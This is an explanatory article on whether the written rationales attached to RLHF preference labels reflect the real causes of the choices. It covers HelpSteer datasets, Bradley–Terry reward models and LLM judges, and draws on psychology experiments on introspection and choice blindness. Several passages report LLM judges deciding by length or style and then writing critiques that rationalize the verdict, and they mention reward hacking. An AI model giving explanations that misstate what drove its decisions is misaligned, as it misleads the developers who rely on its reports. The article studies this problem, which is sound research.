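# Do the Reasons Given for Preference Labels Reflect the Real Ones?

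## What is a preference rationale, and what would make it the real reason?

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person or language model judged better. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The labels matter most where no program can check the answer. Software can test whether a piece of code works, but somebody has to read two stories to decide which is more engaging.

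Many preference labels come with a rationale, a sentence or two in which the annotator or judging model gives a reason for the choice. Rationales are mainly for people to read. If a newly trained chatbot pads its answers or flatters its users, a developer can read the rationales to try to work out what the annotators were rewarding. This works only to the extent that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the labels. An annotator who picked a response on a vague good impression still has to give a reason, and can sincerely give one that had little to do with the choice.

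### How two responses become a label

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published several preference datasets under the name HelpSteer, along with the instructions its annotators worked from. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators read a prompt and two responses, then chose a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The researchers left out zero because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Under the guidelines, annotators were to judge responses first on how well they followed the prompt's instructions, then on correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If two responses tied on everything, they were to choose the shorter one. Each annotator also wrote a justification in a free-text box.

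Three to five people scored each pair independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result, but discarded the pair if those three scores spanned more than two points. For example, if the scores were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would discard the pair. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to about −0.3, which rounds to zero. A pair that rounds to zero has no winner, so they left it out of training too.

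The final label is therefore calculated from several annotators' scores, and no single person's reason explains it. For the version of the dataset with one justification per pair, Wang and colleagues picked the justification at random from those written by annotators whose score matched the overall result, so even a perfectly honest rationale in that version explains only one annotator's score.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the page for a later dataset in the series, prints some records in full. This is one of them, with the texts shortened:

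| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | After a long exchange about a Python program that divides jobs between two programmers, the user quotes one line and asks for its `<=` sign to become `<` |
| Response 1 | Agrees, and prints the whole program again with the sign changed |
| Response 2 | Prints only the changed line, with a sentence on what the change does |
| Label | −2: Response 1 is better (all three annotators gave −2) |
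| Rationale, first annotator | Response 1 has the full code and is usable at once; Response 2 is "technically correct" but leaves the user work to do |
| Rationale, second annotator | Response 1 has the complete corrected code, in spite of a needless apology; Response 2 shows one line and does not modify the original code |
| Rationale, third annotator | Response 1 meets the request accurately and its code works as expected |

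Two annotators cite completeness and the third cites accuracy. The third annotator's statement is true in that the program in Response 1 returns the right count on both examples the user had supplied earlier. But Response 2 also makes the change the user asked for, as the first annotator concedes, so accuracy is a weak reason to prefer Response 1. Response 1 is also much longer, which none of the annotators mention. The record is consistent with their having chosen it for its completeness, for its length, or because it looked like a finished piece of work.

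A second record on the same page is about a program that scrambles text. Its scores are −1, −3 and −2, which average to −2. One annotator writes that the winning response "needs some improvements", while another praises it as a complete solution. The label doesn't show this tension between their reasons.

### From labels to a reward model

People cannot compare every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

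$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any conversation before it, $y_c$ is the response the annotators chose, and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns each response a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, as its score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

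Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices probable by lowering the loss $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ over all the pairs. If the two responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 and training changes the weights much more. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score by itself means little. The best reward model in the 2024 HelpSteer work, for example, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so that a "much better" pair had more effect on training than a "slightly better" one. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 91.5 to 92.7.

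The formula has no place for a rationale. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) prepares the dataset for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each record, it uses the sign of the overall score to tell the chosen response from the rejected one, then returns the prompt and the two responses without the annotators' reasons. If someone replaced every rationale in the dataset with a lie, training would still produce the same ordinary reward model, but the lies would mislead a developer who later read them to find out why the model turned out as it did.

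In their 2024 work, Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out the annotator's full justification before naming the preferred response, and another to name only the preferred response. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0. The researchers warn that their dataset was small, at about 6,600 tasks, and that the justifications were free-form, so other data might give a different result.

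A reward model picks up any regularity in which responses win, whether or not an annotator wrote it down. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model trained on their English-language labels against pairs in which one response was right and the other wrong. The model scored the right response higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when only the wrong one was long-winded. Another of their reward models, trained on the multilingual labels, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% under the same change, so sensitivity to length varies with the training labels.

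Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. In the method that worked best for Wang and colleagues in 2024, the chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm compared each score with the average of the other three, then made above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its average answer on another benchmark also grew by about a quarter, from 1,729 characters to 2,200. The researchers took a good result on a length-corrected benchmark as a sign that the extra text was worthwhile. A developer less sure of that would naturally check the annotators' rationales for evidence that they had been rewarding length.

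### Judges that write before they decide

A language model can also do the annotator's job. Researchers call a general-purpose model an LLM judge when it is instructed to compare two responses, which it does by writing a comparison that ends with a verdict. A generative reward model is a language model trained further for this work, usually on preference labels. It writes a critique before giving its score or ranking, whereas a Bradley–Terry model returns only a number.

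In 2025 Wang and colleagues estimated that a judgement with a written critique takes more than a hundred times as much compute as one from an ordinary reward model, and thought this made the approach much less practical for RLHF. NVIDIA was using it for RLHF by the end of that year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes turning a 235-billion-parameter language model into a generative reward model, arguing that such models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduce reward hacking, in which the model under training finds ways to score well without answering well. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative reward model reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this for every pair of responses to a prompt, and a separate adjustment to the scores then favours shorter answers. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses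 a simpler scheme, in which a response earns 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In each case the model under training receives a number without the critique.

HelpSteer's human annotators choose and then explain, so their explanations can at best report what caused the choice. When a language model writes a critique before its verdict, the critique can be part of the cause, because the model generates each word from all the text before it. But the usual training gives little assurance that the critique affects the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream method as rewarding a generative reward model for ending on the correct label. With only two possible labels, a model that guesses is right half the time, and a poor critique followed by a correct guess receives full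 reward.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, describe how a model can settle on a winner by length or style and then write judgements to support it. In their experiments, training on labels alone raised the accuracy of the final verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of the judgements on individual criteria, measured against evaluations drawn from human feedback, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The written judgements therefore got worse by human standards, but the fall doesn't show what was deciding the verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also found that two of OpenAI's models, used as judges, could reach the same correct verdict with quite different written reasons.

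### Causes and justifications

The question "Why did you prefer Response 1?" can be answered with a justification or a cause, which people tend not to distinguish in ordinary speech. A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of the verdict, given the responses and the written criteria. Anyone can check it by reading the two responses, without knowing anything about the annotator. A cause is whatever led this particular annotator or model to the verdict on this occasion, and it can't be identified from the responses alone.

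An annotator may favor Response 1 in the record above because it looks like a finished program, and the verdict may still be correct because the user did need the whole program. In that case the justification is sound, but it did not cause the verdict. Conversely, "It was longer" might be the annotator's real reason, but it doesn't justify the verdict under guidelines that penalize needless length.

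A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that produced the label, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) draws this distinction for LLM judges, and uses the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of explanations that persuade human readers but cite features that did not cause the decision. Plausibility can harm someone debugging a dataset, because people are less likely to investigate a reason that convinces them. A faithful but embarrassing rationale, such as "I didn't read the second one to the end", would be far more useful. The writer's sincerity doesn't help the developer much either, because people can honestly give a reason that was not the cause, which psychologists call confabulation. In a file of labels, a confabulated reason looks just like a true one.

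A rationale can be unfaithful by omission, which leaves out a factor that helped produce the label, or by fabrication, which cites a factor that did not. An annotator influenced only by length who writes "more accurate" does both. Some omission is unavoidable. HelpSteer's later guidelines, for example, ask for 10 to 50 words, which is rarely enough to list every cause of a judgement about a page of text. Brevity does not excuse fabrication, though. An omission may keep a developer from learning that length mattered, and a fabrication may lead them to hire experts to re-check the facts in thousands of responses even though accuracy did not decide the labels.

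### The counterfactual criterion

A factor was a real reason for a verdict if it caused the verdict, meaning that changing that factor alone would have changed the verdict or its probability. The definition includes probability because a language model that samples its words, or a tired annotator, can give different verdicts on the same pair. A factor that lowers a response's chance of winning from 90% to 60% has mattered, even if the response would still usually win.

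Tapwal and colleagues turn this into an equation for factors that ought to have no influence at all, such as a tag saying which system wrote a summary. They call a judge cue-invariant if, among other things,

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

where $r$ is the judge's ranking, $X$ the texts and $C$ the tag or other cue. They keep the texts fixed and hide the tag, show it, or swap it for a false one. If the probabilities move, the tag was among the causes, whatever the explanation cites.

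Tapwal and colleagues also give an equation for faithfulness, $\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$, where $r$ is the ranking, $X$ is the evidence and $e$ is the explanation. It means that once someone knows the evidence, reading the explanation should not change what ranking they expect. The equation does not work well as a definition. A judge that always ranks the same texts the same way satisfies it whatever the explanation contains. If a judge's ranking varies from run to run, even a perfectly honest explanation fails the test, because it reveals which response won. Tapwal and colleagues do not rely on the equation in practice. They note that nobody can observe all the evidence, and test the cues instead.

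A small invented example shows how the criterion works on a single label. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response comes out ahead on this rule:

$$\text{preference} = 1.0 \times \text{accuracy difference} + 0.8 \times \text{length difference}$$

A positive total means Response 1 wins. In pair 1, Response 1 is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than Response 2. In pair 2, it is half a unit less accurate and one unit longer.

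| | Accuracy difference | Length difference | Total | Total with lengths equal | Total with accuracy equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +1 | +1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Pair 2 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Response 1 wins in both pairs, and both times the judge's rationale is "more accurate". In pair 1 the rationale names a real reason for the verdict, though it omits that length also helped. Response 1 is more accurate, which counted in its favour, and it would still have won if the two responses had been equally long. In pair 2 the rationale is false, because Response 1's accuracy counted against it and it would have lost if the lengths had been equal. The same rule produced both labels, and a developer who read only the rationales could not tell the two cases apart. Faithfulness therefore has to be assessed for each rationale and the verdict it explains, and knowing that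 a judge cares about accuracy in general is not enough.

Pair 1 also shows a problem with the criterion. Response 1 still wins if only its length advantage is removed, and it still wins, by 0.8, if only its accuracy advantage is removed. If a factor had to change the verdict to count as a reason, neither would count, which is absurd because removing both would leave the responses tied. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the standard example is a firing squad in which no single marksman's shot made the difference. Comparing probabilities solves the problem for pair 1. If the judge is noisy and the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model turns totals into probabilities, Response 1 wins 86% of the time with both advantages, 73% with the lengths equal and 69% with the accuracy equal, so both factors mattered by roughly similar amounts.

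Probabilities do not always help. Suppose an annotator always rejects responses that are in the wrong language or invent a source. If a response does both, it is still certain to lose after either fault is fixed alone. A tester can fix one fault first and then test the other, but this multiplies the number of trials, and the tester has to guess which factors to combine.

Overdetermination is rare. A more common problem is that a true rationale can explain very little of the preference. If the same judge compares a pair in which Response 1 is a tenth of a unit more accurate and one unit longer, the total is +0.9, and Response 1 wins 71% of the time. Making the accuracy equal lowers that to 69%, while making the lengths equal lowers it to 52%. An expert who checked the rationale "more accurate" against the texts would pass it, because Response 1 is more accurate and accuracy did push the judge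 toward it, but the preference came almost entirely from length.

The criterion also requires changing one factor *alone*, and some factors are hard to change separately. A tester can swap a tag without touching the response, but can't change the response's length without changing something else. Shortening Response 1 in the Python record would mean deleting code, which would make the response less complete. Padding Response 2 to the same length with chatter would make it worse in a different way. So if an annotator wrote "complete" but was actually swayed by length, no single edit to that record would prove it. A tester would need many pairs in which the longer response is the less complete one.

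## How well do people know why they chose?

If annotators knew what had swayed them and wrote it down, nobody would need to test their reasons. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about whether people know what sways them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that their explanations are mostly educated guesses. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people described their own choices far more accurately than specialists had expected. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments involved very different kinds of cause.

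### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson presented their most famous experiment as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried look. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

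In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did quick tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that they liked the Tide box, or that their mother used Tide.

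People also credited factors that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact.

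Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at guessing which factors would matter. Some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. A person who cited some other cause may also have been right. Since the word pairs raised the intended answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave one would probably have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may have been the real reason.

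### Where the explanations come from

People readily explain their choices when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do so by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they share with others in their culture. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that he had asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found the obvious answer, and checked only that the people he most disliked had not been there, though this would feel to him like introspection.

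On this account, an explanation is true when the real cause happens to be one that people would think of. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason, because the blow is memorable and an obvious reason for dislike. People who prefer a stocking because of its place on a table cite its weave instead, because weave is a sensible reason to prefer a stocking. Similarly, an annotator swayed by a response's length will readily think of "more accurate" as the reason.

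### Could an outsider have guessed as well?

A correct explanation might come from introspection or from a good guess, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders, who cannot introspect on someone else's choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts from reader to reader: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered the same questions from a brief summary of each fact.

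The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers accurately reported what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers were slightly more accurate, at 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers were very inaccurate, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

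This standard is also useful for preference data. If someone who had read the guidelines but neither response could have predicted that a rationale would cite accuracy, the developer learns nothing new from that rationale, even if it is true.

### What the critics said

Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that several of the experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their reasons. One obvious weakness of the correlations above is that Nisbett and Bellows averaged the readers' reports before comparing them with the observers' average. Averaging removes the differences between readers, which is where private knowledge would show. If one reader found the spilled coffee endearing, another found it careless, and both reported this correctly, their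 average would match an outsider's guess that the coffee made little difference.

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental "process" that people supposedly cannot report. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know what they were attending to, what they felt and intended, and even some intermediate results of their thinking. Without a definition, a defender of the theory can reclassify any correct report as knowledge of a result rather than of a process. Smith and Miller called the position unfalsifiable, although the observer comparison does offer one way to refute it. This dispute hardly matters to a developer debugging a dataset, who needs annotators to name the features of a response that influenced their choice, whether or not they can observe their own mental processes.

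Another objection is more awkward for preference data. Nisbett and Wilson defined the effect of the spilled coffee as a difference between people who had read about it and people who had not, which participants could not observe because each belonged to only one group. Annotators face the same difficulty. They never see the same pair with the lengths made equal, so even an honest and attentive annotator has to guess whether length mattered.

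Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the observer comparison was confounded and that the data did not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, the hints participants use to work out what a researcher expects of them.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend the shoppers in the stocking experiment by developing an argument of Smith and Miller's. People examined the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compared each pair with the one before it and switched unless the new pair was worse, she would always end up with the right-most of the identical pairs, even though she thought only about quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that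 choice.

This defends the shopper's sincerity better than it defends her explanation. Some people chose the left-most pair, which nobody following the rule would have done. Even for those who did follow it, rearranging the stockings would have changed which pair they took, whereas the pairs did not differ in quality. By the counterfactual criterion, order was a real reason for the choice and "better quality" was not. A developer would want to know if annotators favour whichever response they read last, whatever rule leads them to do so.

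*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) offers a different defence of introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, the stocking experiment cannot show that shoppers misperceived their own process of deciding, because it tested their beliefs about what had caused that process. This defence may succeed for introspection, but it does not extend to rationales, because rationales have to name causes and HelpSteer's annotators write them by looking back.

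In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony objected that the goods were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to report and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Antony likened this to judging people's colour vision by testing it in low light. The objection is fair against a general verdict on introspection, but preference datasets contain similar pairs. NVIDIA's annotators had no zero on their scale, so when two responses seemed equally good, they still had to pick a winner and justify it. Only those who remembered the rule about choosing the shorter response had a true reason to give.

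In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered their own studies of choice blindness to fill the gap.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

Other psychologists have studied people's habits over many judgements instead of the causes of a single one. Their method, policy capturing, draws on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge infers what they can't observe directly from a set of cues, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The judge rates dozens of cases that vary on the same cues. The researcher then uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce the ratings, and compares them with the weights the judge says they used, stated for example by dividing 100 points among the cues.

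Older studies found poor agreement between the weights people said they gave to different cues and the weights fitted to their choices. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study in which 13 stockbrokers selected stocks using eight indicators. Their stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones.

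Nisbett and Wilson were surprised to find any agreement, and attributed it to training. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists learn formal rules for weighing evidence, so they could state roughly the right weights before seeing any cases. Annotators have also studied a set of rules, so it is hard to tell whether they are reporting how they judged or remembering how they were supposed to judge. As a control, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking judges what weights they learned, or what weights a colleague would use, and crediting them with self-knowledge only if their reports about themselves are more accurate than those answers.

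The older studies may also have underestimated how well people know their own reasons. They often asked people only once, after hundreds of judgements, how much weight they had given each factor. In one study that Newell and Shanks review, doctors did better when they only had to recognize their own habits. They made prescribing decisions about 130 invented patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance.

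Cues that usually occur together can also make people seem more confused about their own judgements than they are. A doctor may treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. If a researcher invents patients with only one of them, to separate their effects in a regression, the doctor relies on whichever is present. The regression then assigns each sign a moderate weight, while the doctor reasonably calls both very important. An annotator who takes length as a sign of completeness could look equally confused.

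Morris and colleagues find a more basic fault in the work of the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but many people take shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute and ignoring the rest. If a researcher fits the wrong formula to their choices, the weights will be wrong, and an accurate self-report will look like a mistake. Most of the studies also used small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences for them.

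### One hundred choices over nine attributes

Morris and colleagues designed their own experiments to avoid these faults. Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table by the same nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, with ratings for attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to describe it. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

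The researchers then worked out from the choices alone how each person had decided. In their fullest model, the value of an option is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight that the person places on that attribute. The researchers also fitted three shortcuts. A person might use a single attribute, give every attribute they care about the same weight, or note which option is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Some of these can be combined, which makes six possible methods in all. Only 40% of participants used the full weighing that earlier researchers had taken for granted.

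| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Link between reported and fitted use of shortcuts (β) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Named the whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers' mean correlation for weights | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

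People knew well how much weight they had given each attribute. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which makes a perfect score easy to get, but excluding them lowered the averages only a little. People were much less sure how they had combined the attributes. The β in the table is a standardized regression coefficient, where 0 means no relationship and values near 0.25 are modest.

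Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal traits the researchers measured, including people's ratings of their self-insight, predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore couldn't find the accurate annotators by asking them how well they know themselves.

The remaining two studies repeated the observer comparison but gave observers far more information than Nisbett and Bellows did. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The original participants had no such bonus and still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person before averaging, so the results took individual quirks into account. The participants' advantage over observers is evidence of self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's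 standard.

Participants may have relied on what they already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, rather than on introspection. However, those with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. Morris and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely but do not rule it out.

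The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the choice method, predicting that 36% of participants would name it correctly.

### Which experiment is more like comparing two AI answers?

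The home-renters had almost no information beyond the nine attributes in the table, and the questionnaire covered the same nine. The researchers also shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two homes. If some people favoured the home on the right, that would have added noise to the fitted weights, but the questionnaire did not cover position. The high correlations therefore cannot show that people would have noticed a position effect. Morris and colleagues suggest testing something similar by influencing choices with subtle visual cues and asking people how their decisions changed. In the stocking experiment, position affected the shoppers' choices, and there was no real difference in quality for them to report.

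The two sets of results are consistent if people report accurately on causes that are few, visible and obviously relevant, and inaccurately on causes they did not notice or would think irrelevant. Nisbett and Wilson predicted something close to this in 1977. They expected people to report accurately when the real causes come to mind easily and seem plausible, and when there are few plausible factors that had no influence.

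Annotators who compare two long AI answers have some of the home-renters' advantages. Their guidelines name a few criteria, and they can write the rationale soon after choosing. Some pairs also differ in one obvious way. If one program runs and the other crashes, an annotator who writes "Response 2 doesn't work" is very probably giving the real reason.

In most other respects, annotators are closer to the people choosing stockings. They have to form an impression from a page or more of text, without being given scores for each response's accuracy and clarity. Length, layout and tone can all affect that impression. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of order and position, which seem absurd as reasons for judging quality. They also expected people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. For example, an annotator may prefer a response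 because it did not lecture the user, and then praise it for clarity. Two long answers differ in dozens of ways, so an annotator can always find a respectable reason that played no part in the choice.

The film results are also a reason for caution. The clarity of an answer is more like a film's quality of dialogue than a home's size, and the correlation for films was only 0.57. The films differed from the homes in other ways, so the vagueness of their attributes may not explain the lower correlation. But even the people choosing films had a printed rating for every attribute, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly.

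A rationale also has to explain a single choice, whereas the home-renters described a pattern over a hundred. The nearest evidence on single choices comes from a 2006 experiment that Newell and Shanks describe. After every prediction, participants rated how much they had relied on each cue, and their ratings agreed well with weights fitted to short runs of predictions. Giving the ratings did not affect how well people predicted, although in other experiments giving reasons has changed people's choices. But here too, the researchers had listed the cues in advance.

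For two long answers of similar quality, the stocking experiment is the better guide. A weak influence such as position can decide the label only when the responses are otherwise nearly equal, which is also when the annotator has the least to report. Rationales for labels decided this way are therefore likely to be among the least reliable in the dataset.

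## Will annotators and LLM judges defend a label they did not give?

Researchers rarely know for certain why someone made a choice, which makes it hard to tell a true explanation from a false one. Choice blindness experiments can reveal false explanations by secretly swapping the option a participant chose for the one they rejected, then asking them to explain their choice. If the participant praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot have been the reason for their choice.

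### The face experiment

Johansson (2006), *Choice Blindness*, reprints the original experiment, which he and three colleagues had published a year earlier. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph, and on some trials they explained their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

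Participants objected immediately in 13% of the 354 swapped trials. Including what they mentioned in later interviews raised this to 26% at most. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

Of the explanations people gave for swaps they had not noticed, 13.3% cited something that only the substituted face had. One man, handed a photo of the woman he had rejected, said he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other woman, and added, "I like earrings!" The woman he had originally chosen wore none. Another 11.2% of the explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone said that a woman with a solemn face was smiling. Many of the others, such as praise for a nice chin, could have been about either woman.

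### Do reasons for swapped choices read differently?

Hall and colleagues expected huge differences between the explanations people gave for real and swapped choices, but in the first experiment, raters found both kinds equally emotional, specific and confident. For their 2006 analysis, the researchers recorded a new set of explanations from 80 people and discarded those where people noticed the swap. This left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. In half the study, the experimenter encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute.

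The researchers compared the explanations on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter and word length. They found two differences, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8% in explanations of swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the recordings from the first experiment, and neither is statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

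They also used latent semantic analysis, a technique that learns which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, then maps each explanation to a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. This too found little difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Word counts alone showed more than twenty significant differences between men's and women's explanations, so the methods were not simply too insensitive to find anything.

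### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference labels. Fifty participants hired through the website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response, stated that the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked for a justification. On four of these trials, each participant was shown the response they had rejected.

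Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). This interval is too narrow because it assumes independent trials, but each person contributed four and only 11 people objected to any swap. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which response they described, with manual checks.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
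| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Traceable to the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped response had one |
| Traceable to the original response | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Generic | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one pair, both responses addressed why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the one that said people had associated the devil with Venus, which shines like a star in the morning. The justification page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information", citing the claim about brightness.

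If the participant was sincere, that is a clear confabulation, but only 21% of the justifications were demonstrably like this. The generic ones may have been honest accounts of a vague impression, though they would be useless to a developer.

Wu's design also made the swaps easy to miss. The justification page did not label the response as A or B or show the two responses side by side, whereas many professional annotation platforms show both throughout. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of them may have had little preference to remember. Trained annotators with both responses in view might well catch more swaps.

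### Did they really fail to notice?

People may notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and on average they widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

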